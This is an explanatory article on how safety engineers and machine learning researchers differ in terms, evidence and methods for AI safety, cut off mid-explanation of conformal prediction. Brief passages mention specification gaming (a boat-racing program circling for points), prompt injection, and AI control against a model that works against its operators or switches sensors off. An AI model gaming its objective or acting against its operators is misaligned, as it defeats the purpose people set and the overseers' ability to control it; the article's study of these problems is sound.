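# How computer scientists and engineers work together on AI safety: shared terms, contributions and obstacles

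## Who are the two communities, and how far apart are they?

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and two professions have a large stake in it. Safety engineers come from fields such as mechanical, civil, electrical and aerospace engineering. Their job is to find the ways a machine or plant could hurt someone and to keep the chance of that low enough. Machine learning researchers come mostly from computer science. They build and study systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as the camera software that spots pedestrians for a self-driving car and the large language models behind chatbots.

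Engineers had spent decades making aircraft and reactors safe before learned systems worked well enough to use in machines. Their methods rely on a written description of what each part is supposed to do. For a learned system, the closest thing to that description is a set of examples.

### What a safety engineer does

Safety engineers work on safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can injure people or cause other serious harm: flight controls, train brakes, ventilators, chemical plants. They take their basic vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a document that two international standards bodies publish for the people who write safety standards. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, compare its definitions with those in the standards for particular industries and find them compatible. The terms are:

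- **Harm**: injury to people or damage to their health, or damage to property or the environment.
- **Hazard**: a potential source of harm.
- **Risk**: the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm.
- **Tolerable risk**: the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".
- **Safety**: freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

The definition of risk does not specify how to combine probability with severity. The simplest way is to multiply them. Suppose one hazard in a plant would kill 100 people and happens once in 10,000 years, while another would kill one person and happens once a century. Each would kill 0.01 people a year on average. People may still tolerate the second and refuse the first, so tolerable risk needs its own definition. What counts as tolerable also depends on context. Passengers on a commercial flight expect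 a lower risk than the crew of the same aircraft on a military mission, and the Wright brothers accepted a far higher risk than either group.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes how safety engineers work. They start with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the system could cause harm. They estimate how severe and how probable each harm is, then add safeguards until the risk falls below a tolerable level. They usually divide the tolerable risk among subsystems, such as the brakes and the sensors. Many follow the V-model, a development process that runs down from written requirements through design to the individual parts, then back up through tests that check each level against its requirements.

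Much of a safety analysis depends on where the machine will work. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) gives the example of a robot that moves among people. The engineer has to draw on several safety standards at once, and a home with one isolated elderly resident presents different hazards from an institution with trained staff.

The engineer ultimately delivers a design and the evidence for it. In many industries, this evidence takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator or certifier can examine it before anyone is exposed to the system. Aviation has a very good safety record. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

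Robert Griffin's career is one example of the training. He directs product safety at IBM and sat on the National Academies committee. He has a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, has since spent more than thirty years in industry, and chairs an international committee that writes product safety standards.

### What a machine learning researcher does

Thomas Dietterich, another member of that committee, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and has published more than 200 refereed papers on machine learning. The field judges researchers by their papers. A researcher typically delivers a trained model and a paper reporting its result on a benchmark, a public set of test problems that lets anyone compare models. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits the field with its own kind of discipline, including shared benchmarks, reproducibility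 checklists and the release of code and data.

Training works roughly as follows. To build a pedestrian detector, researchers collect images and pair each image x with the correct answer y, its label. The model is a mathematical function f with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. A loss function ℓ gives a penalty for each wrong or inaccurate answer, and the training algorithm changes the parameters step by step to shrink the average penalty over all n examples:

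L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Researchers then test the model on images they kept out of training. If it gets 300 of 10,000 wrong, its test accuracy is 97%. Because that figure is an average, it would be the same even if all 300 mistakes were on images of pedestrians at night. A low loss in training also doesn't guarantee a low loss on the road. Statisticians can prove bounds on the difference, but the National Academies committee notes that the proofs make assumptions that don't hold in practice.

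A large language model is trained by the same kind of procedure, but it first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, so the text itself supplies the labels. It is then trained further for particular tasks.

The two professions therefore look at different parts of the same results. Dietterich told Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that machine learning researchers have generally cared about average-case accuracy, while people who build safety-critical systems worry about the worst case. George Pappas, the control theorist who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers restrict the conditions in which a system may operate until they can reach the safety they want, while machine learning researchers try to make one model work everywhere.

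### Where the division blurs

Software safety developed largely inside computer science departments, so the two communities don't divide neatly into engineers and computer scientists. Tim Kelly wrote his 1998 thesis on managing safety cases in the computer science department at the University of York, and the National Academies committee cites it for the method. Werner Damm, who held a chair for safety-critical embedded systems at Oldenburg, also qualified as a computer scientist. Five of the committee's eleven original members took their highest degree in computer science.

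Engineering is not uniform either. Specialists in structural reliability, which belongs mainly to civil engineering, calculate how likely a load is to exceed the strength of a beam or a dam. Specialists in system safety, which began in aerospace and defence, study whole systems, including accidents in which every part worked as designed. A specialist in one field may know little about the other.

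Most machine learning researchers do not work on safety, though the share of papers about it is growing fast. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences. AI safety papers made up 0.5% of those accepted in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. Silva's narrow definition left out robustness work on ordinary deployed models, which a safety engineer might want to count, and the sorting relied on titles and abstracts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a similar exercise on three large machine learning conferences, puts the share at 8.3% in 2026.

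*A tale of two research communities* (2020), a University of York post, describes two groups of people who call their work AI safety. The first is made up of engineers with a long history of assuring real machines. The second is newer and is concerned with AI that might one day exceed human abilities, and with alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked in York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, wrote the post to introduce each group to the other. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) sets out the continuing dispute over whether the second group's work is a branch of safety engineering or something wider.

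### Two settings for working together

Collaboration takes a different form depending on what the AI is part of.

The first setting is a physical machine with a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the pedestrian detector in a car. Safety engineers already have an established role in this setting. The car has stated operating conditions, and the industry has standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. The model is one part among many, so engineers can compensate for its weaknesses, for example by adding radar and lidar sensors that still work when the camera software fails. However, most of these standards were written without machine learning in mind, and the National Academies committee reports that some forbid certain uses of it.

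The second setting is the general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which has no short list of operating conditions and which people can use for many tasks that its developer never listed. The harms under discussion go well beyond a machine hitting someone, and include help with building weapons and the loss of human control over the system. The companies that develop the most capable models decide which dangers call for safeguards in their own published frameworks, which Silva points out they design internally. There is no long-standing certification process through which safety engineers have a say. Engineering ideas, above all the safety case, have arrived mostly by adoption, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) includes the complaint that some AI researchers use the safety-case literature in ways that safety engineers would contest.

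The two communities also tend to rely on different evidence in this second setting. Silva found that 94% of AI safety papers relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% drew on evidence from deployed systems, which a safety engineer would ask for early on. None of the ten alignment papers Navaie checked cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break the central claim. That was a pilot with a single coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs up to 27.8%, so it supports only the conclusion that citing them is uncommon.

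The settings overlap where engineers put general-purpose models into robots or medical equipment. The National Academies committee saw promise in this but judged that such models fell short of safety standards. Its survey of this fast-moving field stopped at the end of 2024, so that judgment may be out of date.

### The National Academies finding

The same report contains the best-known statement of the divide between the two professions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for the study. Pappas's committee had eleven members, one of whom resigned in July 2024. Outside reviewers read the draft. The committee heard from people from both professions, including Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

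The National Academies committee wrote that there is "minimal interaction between the ML [machine learning] and safety engineering communities" and urged them to start talking at conferences, in standards bodies and in universities. Finding 1-1, which the committee called the most important in its report, is that the two communities "have different methods, standards, and cultures that must be reconciled" before machine learning can deliver its potential in physical systems. The committee was blunter about the machine learning side. In its view, machine learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and companies have already put systems on public roads and elsewhere without assuring their safety.

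The committee's finding of "minimal interaction" is the considered judgement of well-placed people and went through review, but the committee gave no count of joint papers, shared projects or citations to support it. The sponsors and the Academies had also asked the committee to identify the gaps between machine learning and safety engineering, including cultural ones, and to propose research to close them, so it was unlikely to report that there was no gap. Most members came from computing, control and aerospace research, and after Damm left, Griffin was the only career specialist in product safety. The committee considered only physical systems and set chatbots aside, so applying its finding to general-purpose models takes a separate argument.

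The committee's claim that the two groups interact little needs data. Its claims about their differences in method are better supported, because anyone can check them by comparing a safety standard with a machine learning paper.

### Attempts to measure the distance

The closest thing to a direct count comes from *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (2021). Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues manually searched conferences and journals from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 papers that dealt with both machine learning and safety. They sorted the papers by topic and type of venue, and a paper could count under more than one topic.

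| Venue | Machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems | Safety of systems that contain machine learning | Machine learning as a tool for safety analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning | 23 | 19 | 11 |

The middle column covers the work where each profession most needs the other. Safety venues and machine learning venues published similar numbers of these papers, so neither side was ignoring the problem. But safety researchers wrote far more often about using machine learning as a tool for their existing work, such as predicting failures, than about the hazards of a machine that contains it. The counts are rough, since the middle column adds up to 41 but Askarpour and colleagues give a total of 36. They had expected to find researchers rushing to use machine learning with little attention to its safety.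 They did not find this in the main sample, but they did at two transport conferences. In six years of one, a symposium on intelligent vehicles, they found no papers on the safety of systems with learned components. These findings don't show whether researchers in one row read, cited or worked with those in another.

Citation studies are broader but less focused on safety. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), about 20% of the literature that AI and machine learning papers cite comes from engineering disciplines, and for computer vision the figure is over 40%. This suggests that machine learning is not isolated from engineering. However, the disciplines the paper names are fields such as control, signal processing and aerospace engineering, and a vision researcher can cite many signal processing papers without ever reading a hazard analysis.

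*Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) examined how research in 20 fields engages with AI, using roughly 80 million publications. Work that engages with AI grew about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022 and spread widely within each field, but its content stayed distinct from the field's other research. If safety engineering follows the same pattern, a growing number of AI papers in its journals would not by itself mean that expertise in AI and safety engineering had mixed.

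Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence of contact between the two communities. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the terms that occur together in AI safety papers and interprets the clusters, which emphasize stability, constraints and robustness, as a natural extension of traditional safety engineering. However, the two communities could have arrived at the same concerns without having met.

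Mapping co-authorship across safety engineering and machine learning conferences would directly test the claim of "minimal interaction", but nobody appears to have published such an analysis. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) did this for a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, where both sides publish at AI conferences. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and the links between the two depended on a small number of authors.

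## Which words do they share but use differently?

Safety engineers and machine learning researchers share many words but often mean different things by them. This can cause more trouble than unfamiliar jargon, because people rarely ask about a word they think they know.

The table below compares ten of these words. The engineering meanings of failure, hazard and threat follow *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) by Heidy Khlaaf, who specialises in the safety of critical systems such as nuclear plants. All the meanings are typical ones, since usage also varies within each field. The examples in the last column are invented.

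| Term | Safety engineering | Machine learning and AI safety research | How the difference causes a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | Often a model's refusal of harmful requests, or its alignment | *The model passed its safety tests.* A hospital assumes that the tests covered wrong drug doses, but they only covered requests for dangerous information. |
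| Failure | Loss of a required function, or performance outside specified limits | Any wrong or unwanted output | *The detector failed on 300 of 10,000 images.* An engineer starts looking for a defect, although the requirement allowed 3% errors. |
| Robustness | Correct operation despite bad inputs or harsh conditions | Little loss of accuracy when the inputs change | *The detector is robust.* The buyer expects it to work with mud on the lens, but the researcher only tried small changes to the pixels. |
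| Reliability | The probability of performing a required function for a stated time under stated conditions | Correct or consistent answers, usually with no stated time | *The model is 99% reliable.* An engineer reads this as a 1% chance of failure per journey. The researcher meant 1% of decisions, and the model makes 1,000 per journey. |
| Validation | Confirming that a system serves its purpose where people will use it | Measuring performance on held-out data, often to choose between versions of a model | *We validated the model on 5,000 scans.* A hospital assumes that doctors tried it with patients. |
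| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | Often a harmful output or ability, and sometimes just another word for risk | *We tested for every hazard on our list.* The list left out correct answers that arrive too late to use. |
| Threat | In security work, an event that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | Any route to serious harm, including the model's own behaviour | *Our threat model includes loss of control.* The security team looks for intruders, but the researcher is worried about the model. |
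| Accident | An unintended event that causes harm, whether or not anyone foresaw it | In an influential 2016 definition, harm that is also unexpected | *We had no accidents this year.* The count leaves out a kind of crash that the designers had predicted. |
| Specification | A written description of required behaviour that other people can test against | The training objective, or sometimes what the designer really wanted | *The robot meets its specification.* The researcher means that it earns a high reward, and the engineer assumes that it passed a list of written tests. |
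| Control | Measuring a process and correcting it to keep it within limits | Preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it works against its operators | *The controls passed every test.* The engineer tested them against broken sensors, and nobody tested them against a model that switches sensors off. |

### Is an aligned system a safe one?

The longest argument, over the first word in the table, is about whether alignment is the core of safety. Many AI researchers treat it as the core, but Khlaaf thinks this is a category mistake.

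Engineers use system requirements to describe the functions that will satisfy stakeholders' intent or needs. Alignment researchers want an AI system's goals and behaviour to match human values. Khlaaf concludes that alignment is one kind of system requirement, because intent and needs also come from what people value. She uses "safety" to mean keeping the system from causing harm, even when it works as its designers intended.

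Her example is an automated car that is approaching a turn. She gives it two requirements, which in simpler words are:

- **System requirement**: the car must get into the correct lane for the turn.
- **Safety requirement**: the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared (m/s²).

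Some numbers show how the two come apart. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and has to change lanes. A van in the other lane is coming up from behind at a legal 30 metres per second. If the car pulls out and holds its speed, the van has to lose 10 metres per second before it reaches the car. If the van brakes at the limit of 2 m/s², the distance it gains on the car while slowing down is:

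d = (speed difference)² / (2 × braking) = 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres

If the car pulls out only 15 metres ahead, the van has to brake at 10² / (2 × 15), or about 3.3 m/s², and harder once its driver's reaction time is included. The car has met its system requirement by reaching the correct lane, but it has broken the safety requirement. To meet both requirements, it would have to wait for a gap, and miss the turn if no gap came.

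Khlaaf worries that developers who confuse the two kinds of requirement will offer "it does what we intended" as evidence of safety. She thinks the problem remains even if the intended values include avoiding harm. A complex system designed to avoid harm can still hurt people in ways nobody explored, so someone still has to carry out a risk assessment.

An AI safety researcher would probably reply that the car in this example isn't aligned. The definition of alignment that Khlaaf quotes refers to human values, and people who want a car to make a turn don't want it to force a van to brake hard. The car followed a narrow instruction but didn't do what people wanted, which is the problem alignment researchers work on. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and lists alignment with human values among the field's main research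 areas. In this account, a misaligned objective is one of the causes of unintended harm.

The researcher could add that the safety requirement works because an engineer knew in advance that sudden lane changes are dangerous. Nobody can write such a rule for every request a chatbot might receive. A model that had really learned to care about the people affected might avoid harms that nobody anticipated.

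Much of this disagreement comes from the definition of alignment. If it means doing what the designer or user intends, Khlaaf is right, since a person who intends harm could have a perfectly aligned system. If it also means avoiding harm to everyone else, her example no longer works. But a company that calls its model aligned in this broader sense is making a much bigger claim, and an engineer would still want to know how often the model causes harm and in what conditions. A model with the right objective can also cause harm because it lacks information or a sensor has broken. Someone must therefore look for hazards separately under either definition, as Khlaaf argues. She also says that alignment shouldn't count as a subset of safety. That is fair for work that only makes a model more helpful, but when a system could hurt people because it has the wrong objective, fixing the objective is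 safety work.

### One problem with two names

AI researchers use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. OpenAI researchers described a well-known example in 2016. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

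Safety engineers call this a problem of incomplete requirements. They assume that an autonomous machine won't fill in anything the requirements leave out, and they look for the worst way it could satisfy each sentence. Suppose a rule says that a warehouse robot must stop when its camera detects a person within two metres. A robot with tape over its camera obeys this rule and still runs into people. An engineer who notices this will rewrite the rule so that the robot may move only while it has fresh evidence that the space ahead is clear.

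Two philosophers make the connection in *What Is AI Safety?*, where they describe research on badly specified rewards as a form of hazard identification.

The two communities have different experience here and could learn from each other. A training algorithm tries a huge number of behaviours and keeps whatever scores well, so it can find gaps in an objective that no human reviewer would think of. Most of the machines that safety engineers have worked on didn't search for gaps. But engineers rarely count on having found every gap, so they restrict where the machine can work and add a separate way to stop it, which limits the damage from a gap that everyone missed.

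### What counts as an accident?

The 2016 definition of an accident in the table comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set much of the field's early technical agenda. The definition covers cases where a designer had an objective or task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". The paper groups these cases by where the technical design process went wrong.

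*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), written for a 2020 workshop, compares three of these problems with real events.

**Safe exploration** is the problem of keeping a system from causing harm while it learns. Raji and Dobbe discuss two fatal crashes, one involving a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and the other an Uber test car in 2018. AI researchers already had terms that seemed to fit. The person supervising the Uber car was looking at a phone, which resembles a problem called "absent supervision". But Uber's managers rarely used their means of checking on operators, and US accident investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla had what researchers call "safe interruptibility", meaning that a person could override it, but the driver had come to rely on the automation and didn't step in. Raji and Dobbe add that both companies were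 in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where failures were to be expected, so "unexpected results" is an odd description of the crashes.

**Avoiding negative side effects** concerns harms that nobody anticipated. Raji and Dobbe object that companies sometimes know about a harm and go ahead because other people will bear it. They also point to harms from building a system, such as poor pay for the workers who label disturbing images.

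**Scalable oversight** is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work takes too much time or money to do often. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on treatment guidelines and published studies. A new cancer drug was then approved based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The centre eventually dropped the project. Raji and Dobbe suggest that developers could accept that some tasks don't suit machine learning, an option one wouldn't think of while looking for a better method of oversight.

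The 2016 vocabulary leaves out important causes in these three cases, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens. Amodei and colleagues set out to classify technical problems, so it isn't surprising that their terms don't cover bad management. But a researcher who knows only those terms may always look for the fault in the software.

### Where does safety end and security begin?

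Lin and colleagues want to separate AI safety from AI security by intent, so that safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks.

They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message with a public formula. Bob does the same calculation on what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, Eve, because unlike noise she can adapt to it. She can rewrite the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have.

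For a language model, wrong medical advice caused by gaps in the training data would be a safety problem. Prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the model text that overrides its instructions, would be a security problem. Either kind of problem can lead to the other, as when someone hacks a car and makes it crash.

Khlaaf instead defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world. If someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, Lin and colleagues would call this a security problem, because a person is deliberately exploiting the system. For Khlaaf it is mainly a safety problem, because the people in danger are outside the system. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 also counts malicious use as a safety issue.

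The intent test is more useful for choosing a defence, as the checksum example shows. Khlaaf's test is better for deciding whose losses to count, since a security analysis can cover a company's data and servers and still leave out harm to the public. Neither test works well for a model that acts against its own operators. Lin and colleagues would class this as a safety problem, because it starts with a misaligned objective and involves no human attacker. But the operators would need defences that work against an opponent that adapts, and those come from security.

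### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

The shared vocabulary can suggest that AI safety is just safety engineering applied to AI. *What Is AI Safety?*, a paper by two philosophers, calls this view the Engineering Conception. The view goes further than the common advice that AI researchers should learn from engineers. It holds that safety engineering has distinctive methods, and that research counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI. The philosophers find the view in a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, who hoped that a broad form of safety engineering would bring together researchers on present-day ethical harms and researchers on extreme risks.

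The philosophers prefer a simpler definition, which they call the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They object that the Engineering Conception would leave out central work that doesn't use engineering methods. For example, some researchers study whether almost any intelligent agent would have reasons to act in ways that harm humans, and others have proposed that governments license models according to the computing power used to train them.

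They also think the Engineering Conception would lead to more harm. The boundaries of a field affect which projects get funding and which experts governments listen to, so useful work outside engineering would lose funding and influence. A developer could claim to take safety seriously while ignoring theoretical and social research. They also say that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They make a similar case against limiting AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems.

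Safety engineers have some good answers to this. Their field already studies operators, managers and regulators as well as machines, so it is broader than the objection suggests. A theoretical argument that certain agents would be dangerous could count as hazard identification, which is how the philosophers themselves classify research on badly specified rewards. As for the lack of an analogue, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) observe in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that new technologies have often brought new hazards and that engineers have adapted their methods to them.

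Existing methods would probably need a lot of adapting for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most standards for managing AI risk were designed for narrow systems and that the most advanced general-purpose models pose "qualitatively novel challenges". That is a good reason to develop new methods, but it doesn't settle which profession should develop them.

The Safety Conception seems the better way to define the field, because it doesn't exclude anyone who can help. But it only requires researchers to aim at reducing harm and sets no standard for the evidence that they have succeeded, which is most of what safety engineers want to contribute. Habli argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that progress will be slow until people share an understanding of what it means for the *use* of AI to be safe. His emphasis on use fits the engineering habit of judging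 a system in a particular application, where someone can collect that evidence.

### Do AI companies borrow the words without the obligations?

Some critics think the problem goes beyond misunderstanding. In 2026 Khlaaf gave an interview about the "AI safety circus" for *Computer Says Kill*, a series from the podcast Computer Says Maybe. In its notes for the series, the podcast accuses the AI industry of trying to "redefine and shrink" an established field and of promoting "sham" safety benchmarks. It refers listeners to her 2025 paper with Sarah Myers West, which contains the full argument. Other podcasts have made the same charge, but muckrAIkers' *The Co-opting of Safety* lists Khlaaf's 2023 paper among its sources, so it is not independent support.

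Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, which often criticises the AI industry, and their paper concerns military uses of general-purpose models. They use the term "safety revisionism" for replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones. Three of their examples are:

- **Safety case.** In their account of established practice, society decides how much risk it will tolerate, analysts turn this into a threshold for a particular system, and the developer writes a safety case to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities instead mentioned a robustness target "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West object that a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target, so it can't also be where the target comes from.
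- **Red-teaming.** In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, red-teaming usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then updating the model. Khlaaf and Myers West think the closest engineering term is stress testing, which means trying extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown ways of failing.
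- **Capability.** A systems engineer uses this word for the ability to carry out a specified course of action under a set of requirements. AI companies use it for what a model can do in general, and they measure it with general sets of tasks. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation regulators never approve a "generic" vehicle. They approve a particular design against particular requirements.

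They also complain that companies promise their models won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" but don't define a catastrophe or give a probability. Engineers who use the term "safety integrity level" have to commit to a number. At level 2, for example, a protective function may fail at most 1% of the times it is needed.

Khlaaf and Myers West rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. An AI company that sets its own risk threshold does both. If it then calls its evidence a safety case, the official who has to approve the system may assume that the system has been through the same process as a nuclear reactor.

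The part of this charge that concerns definitions is easy to check, and it is correct for safety cases and red-teaming. It is much harder to know whether a borrowed word has ever led an official to approve an unsafe system, because comparing definitions can't show that. A change of meaning doesn't prove bad faith either. Cybersecurity specialists took the term "red team" from the military, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that people may be weakening safety principles inadvertently. But a borrowed term can mislead an official even when nobody intends it to, so a company that uses one should explain which of the usual obligations it has accepted.

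## How does each field describe uncertainty?

Safety engineers and machine learning researchers both quantify uncertainty, but they start from different information. A structural engineer has equations for how a beam carries weight, measurements of its strength, and records of past loads. A machine learning researcher has no equation for what makes an image show a pedestrian, so has to estimate a model's reliability from its results on earlier images.

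### Safety factors and the reliability index

The simplest way to allow for uncertainty is to make a structure stronger than it should need to be. The safety factor is the largest load a structure can carry without failing, divided by the load its designers planned for. The safety margin is the difference between these two loads. If a beam can carry 500 kilonewtons (kN) and its designers planned for 300 kN, the safety factor is 500 / 300 = 1.67 and the margin is 200 kN.

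The safety factor leaves out how much the strength and the load vary. Engineers can include this by treating the strength, or resistance, R and the load S as random quantities. Each has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely it varies around the mean. In the simplest case, R and S are independent and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The beam fails when R − S drops below zero. This difference is also normal, with mean μR − μS and standard deviation √(σR² + σS²). The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the mean difference and zero:

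β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Suppose the beam's resistance has a mean of 500 kN and a standard deviation of 50, and the load has a mean of 300 kN and a standard deviation of 40. Then:

β = (500 − 300) / √(50² + 40²) = 200 / 64.0 ≈ 3.1

The failure probability is about 0.0009, or 1 in 1,100. If both standard deviations double, to 100 and 80, the safety factor is still 1.67, but β drops to about 1.6 and the failure probability rises to about 0.06, or 1 in 17. If S is the largest load in fifty years, these are the chances of failure over fifty years.

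Many engineers use partial safety factors, which separately reduce the assumed strength and increase the assumed load. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) shows how to calculate the strength factor from the variability of the strength and a target value of β. A manufacturer whose quality control makes the material more consistent can justify a smaller factor, and so use less material.

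### When the engineer is unsure of the inputs

The calculation above assumes that the engineer knows the means and standard deviations. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is almost never true. Wind, for example, varies from year to year, and uncertainty from such inherent variability is called aleatory. But engineers estimate the pattern of that variation from a limited record, so they also have epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A longer record reduces the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty.

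A probability box, or p-box, can separate random variation from lack of knowledge by putting upper and lower bounds on a distribution. Suppose the records only show that the beam's mean load is between 280 and 320 kN. The reliability index β is then between 2.8 and 3.4, and the failure probability is between 0.0003 and 0.0025. The p-box does not show which values in the range are more likely, and the engineer has to decide whether the upper figure is acceptable.

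A Bayesian analyst would add a second probability distribution to describe beliefs about the mean load. If this distribution is normal, centred on 300 kN with a standard deviation of 20 kN, the average failure probability is about 0.0014. This single figure is convenient, but it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so the reader can't tell how much of the risk better records might rule out. Li and colleagues find that many engineers still mix the two.

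*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), which both fields cite, gives a stronger reason for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can link events that look independent. Suppose a roof collapses only if two beams both fail. There is a 99% chance that the steel is good and each beam fails with probability 0.0001, and a 1% chance that the whole batch is flawed and each fails with probability 0.1. Each beam's overall probability of failure is therefore about 0.0011. An engineer who treats the beams as independent will square this and estimate the chance of collapse at about 1 in 800,000. But a flawed batch weakens both beams, so the actual chance is about 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

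People can also wrongly assume that learned components fail independently. For example, two cameras may look like independent safeguards, but if their software was trained on the same images, both may miss whatever those images left out.

Engineers disagree about how much the distinction matters elsewhere. Hickey found in *Alternative metrics for design decisions* that treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately can lead to a different design. In a separate review of earthquake hazard analysis, the National Academies questioned whether decision-makers need the distinction at all. Analysts at PNNL, a US national laboratory, set out to check whether relabelling an uncertainty would change the conclusions of a safety study. The roof example suggests that the distinction matters most when several parts share the same unknown.

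### Probabilities and calibration in machine learning

A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible label. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated detector gives each of 1,000 images a 0.9 probability of containing a pedestrian, about 900 of them do. A detector is overconfident if only 700 do.

Researchers often correct overconfidence after training with temperature scaling. The classifier calculates a raw score z for each label, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

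probability of label k = exp(zₖ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

K is the number of labels, and T is the temperature. With two labels that score 4 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives the first label a probability of 0.95, and a temperature of 2 gives it 0.82. Researchers choose the T that best fits a set of held-out examples, and they need few examples because they are adjusting only one number. The National Academies committee notes that a car could keep adjusting in use, since it can compare the path it predicted for a pedestrian with where the pedestrian went a few seconds later.

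A calibrated model can still be useless. If 3% of all images contain a pedestrian, a detector that gives every image a probability of 3% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish images with pedestrians from those without.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers often train an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random parameters. For example, five models might each estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian. Estimates close to 0.9 from all five would show agreement, but researchers would take estimates ranging from 0.1 to 0.95 as a sign that the training data didn't settle the question. The National Academies committee recommends ensembles or Bayesian methods for this purpose.

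*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that an ensemble's disagreement can depend on how the researcher trained the models rather than on what information they lack. Under one kind of training, the models converge on the same answer even though the data can't support it. Under another, their disagreement reflects the size of the random starting parameters, which the researcher chose. In one experiment, disagreement shrank about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed the same. These cases are idealised, so they don't show how often ensembles mislead people in practice, but they do show that agreement among models trained on the same data is weak evidence that the data covered everything.

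### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the true one with a stated probability. The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated. Suppose a researcher wants the sets from an image classifier to miss the true label at most 1% of the time. The steps are:

1. Set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training. These are the calibration examples.
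2. Give each image a score for how badly the model did on it. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A confident correct answer scores close to 0, and a confident mistake scores close to 1.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the threshold. For n examples and a target error of α, it is the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here, 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score.
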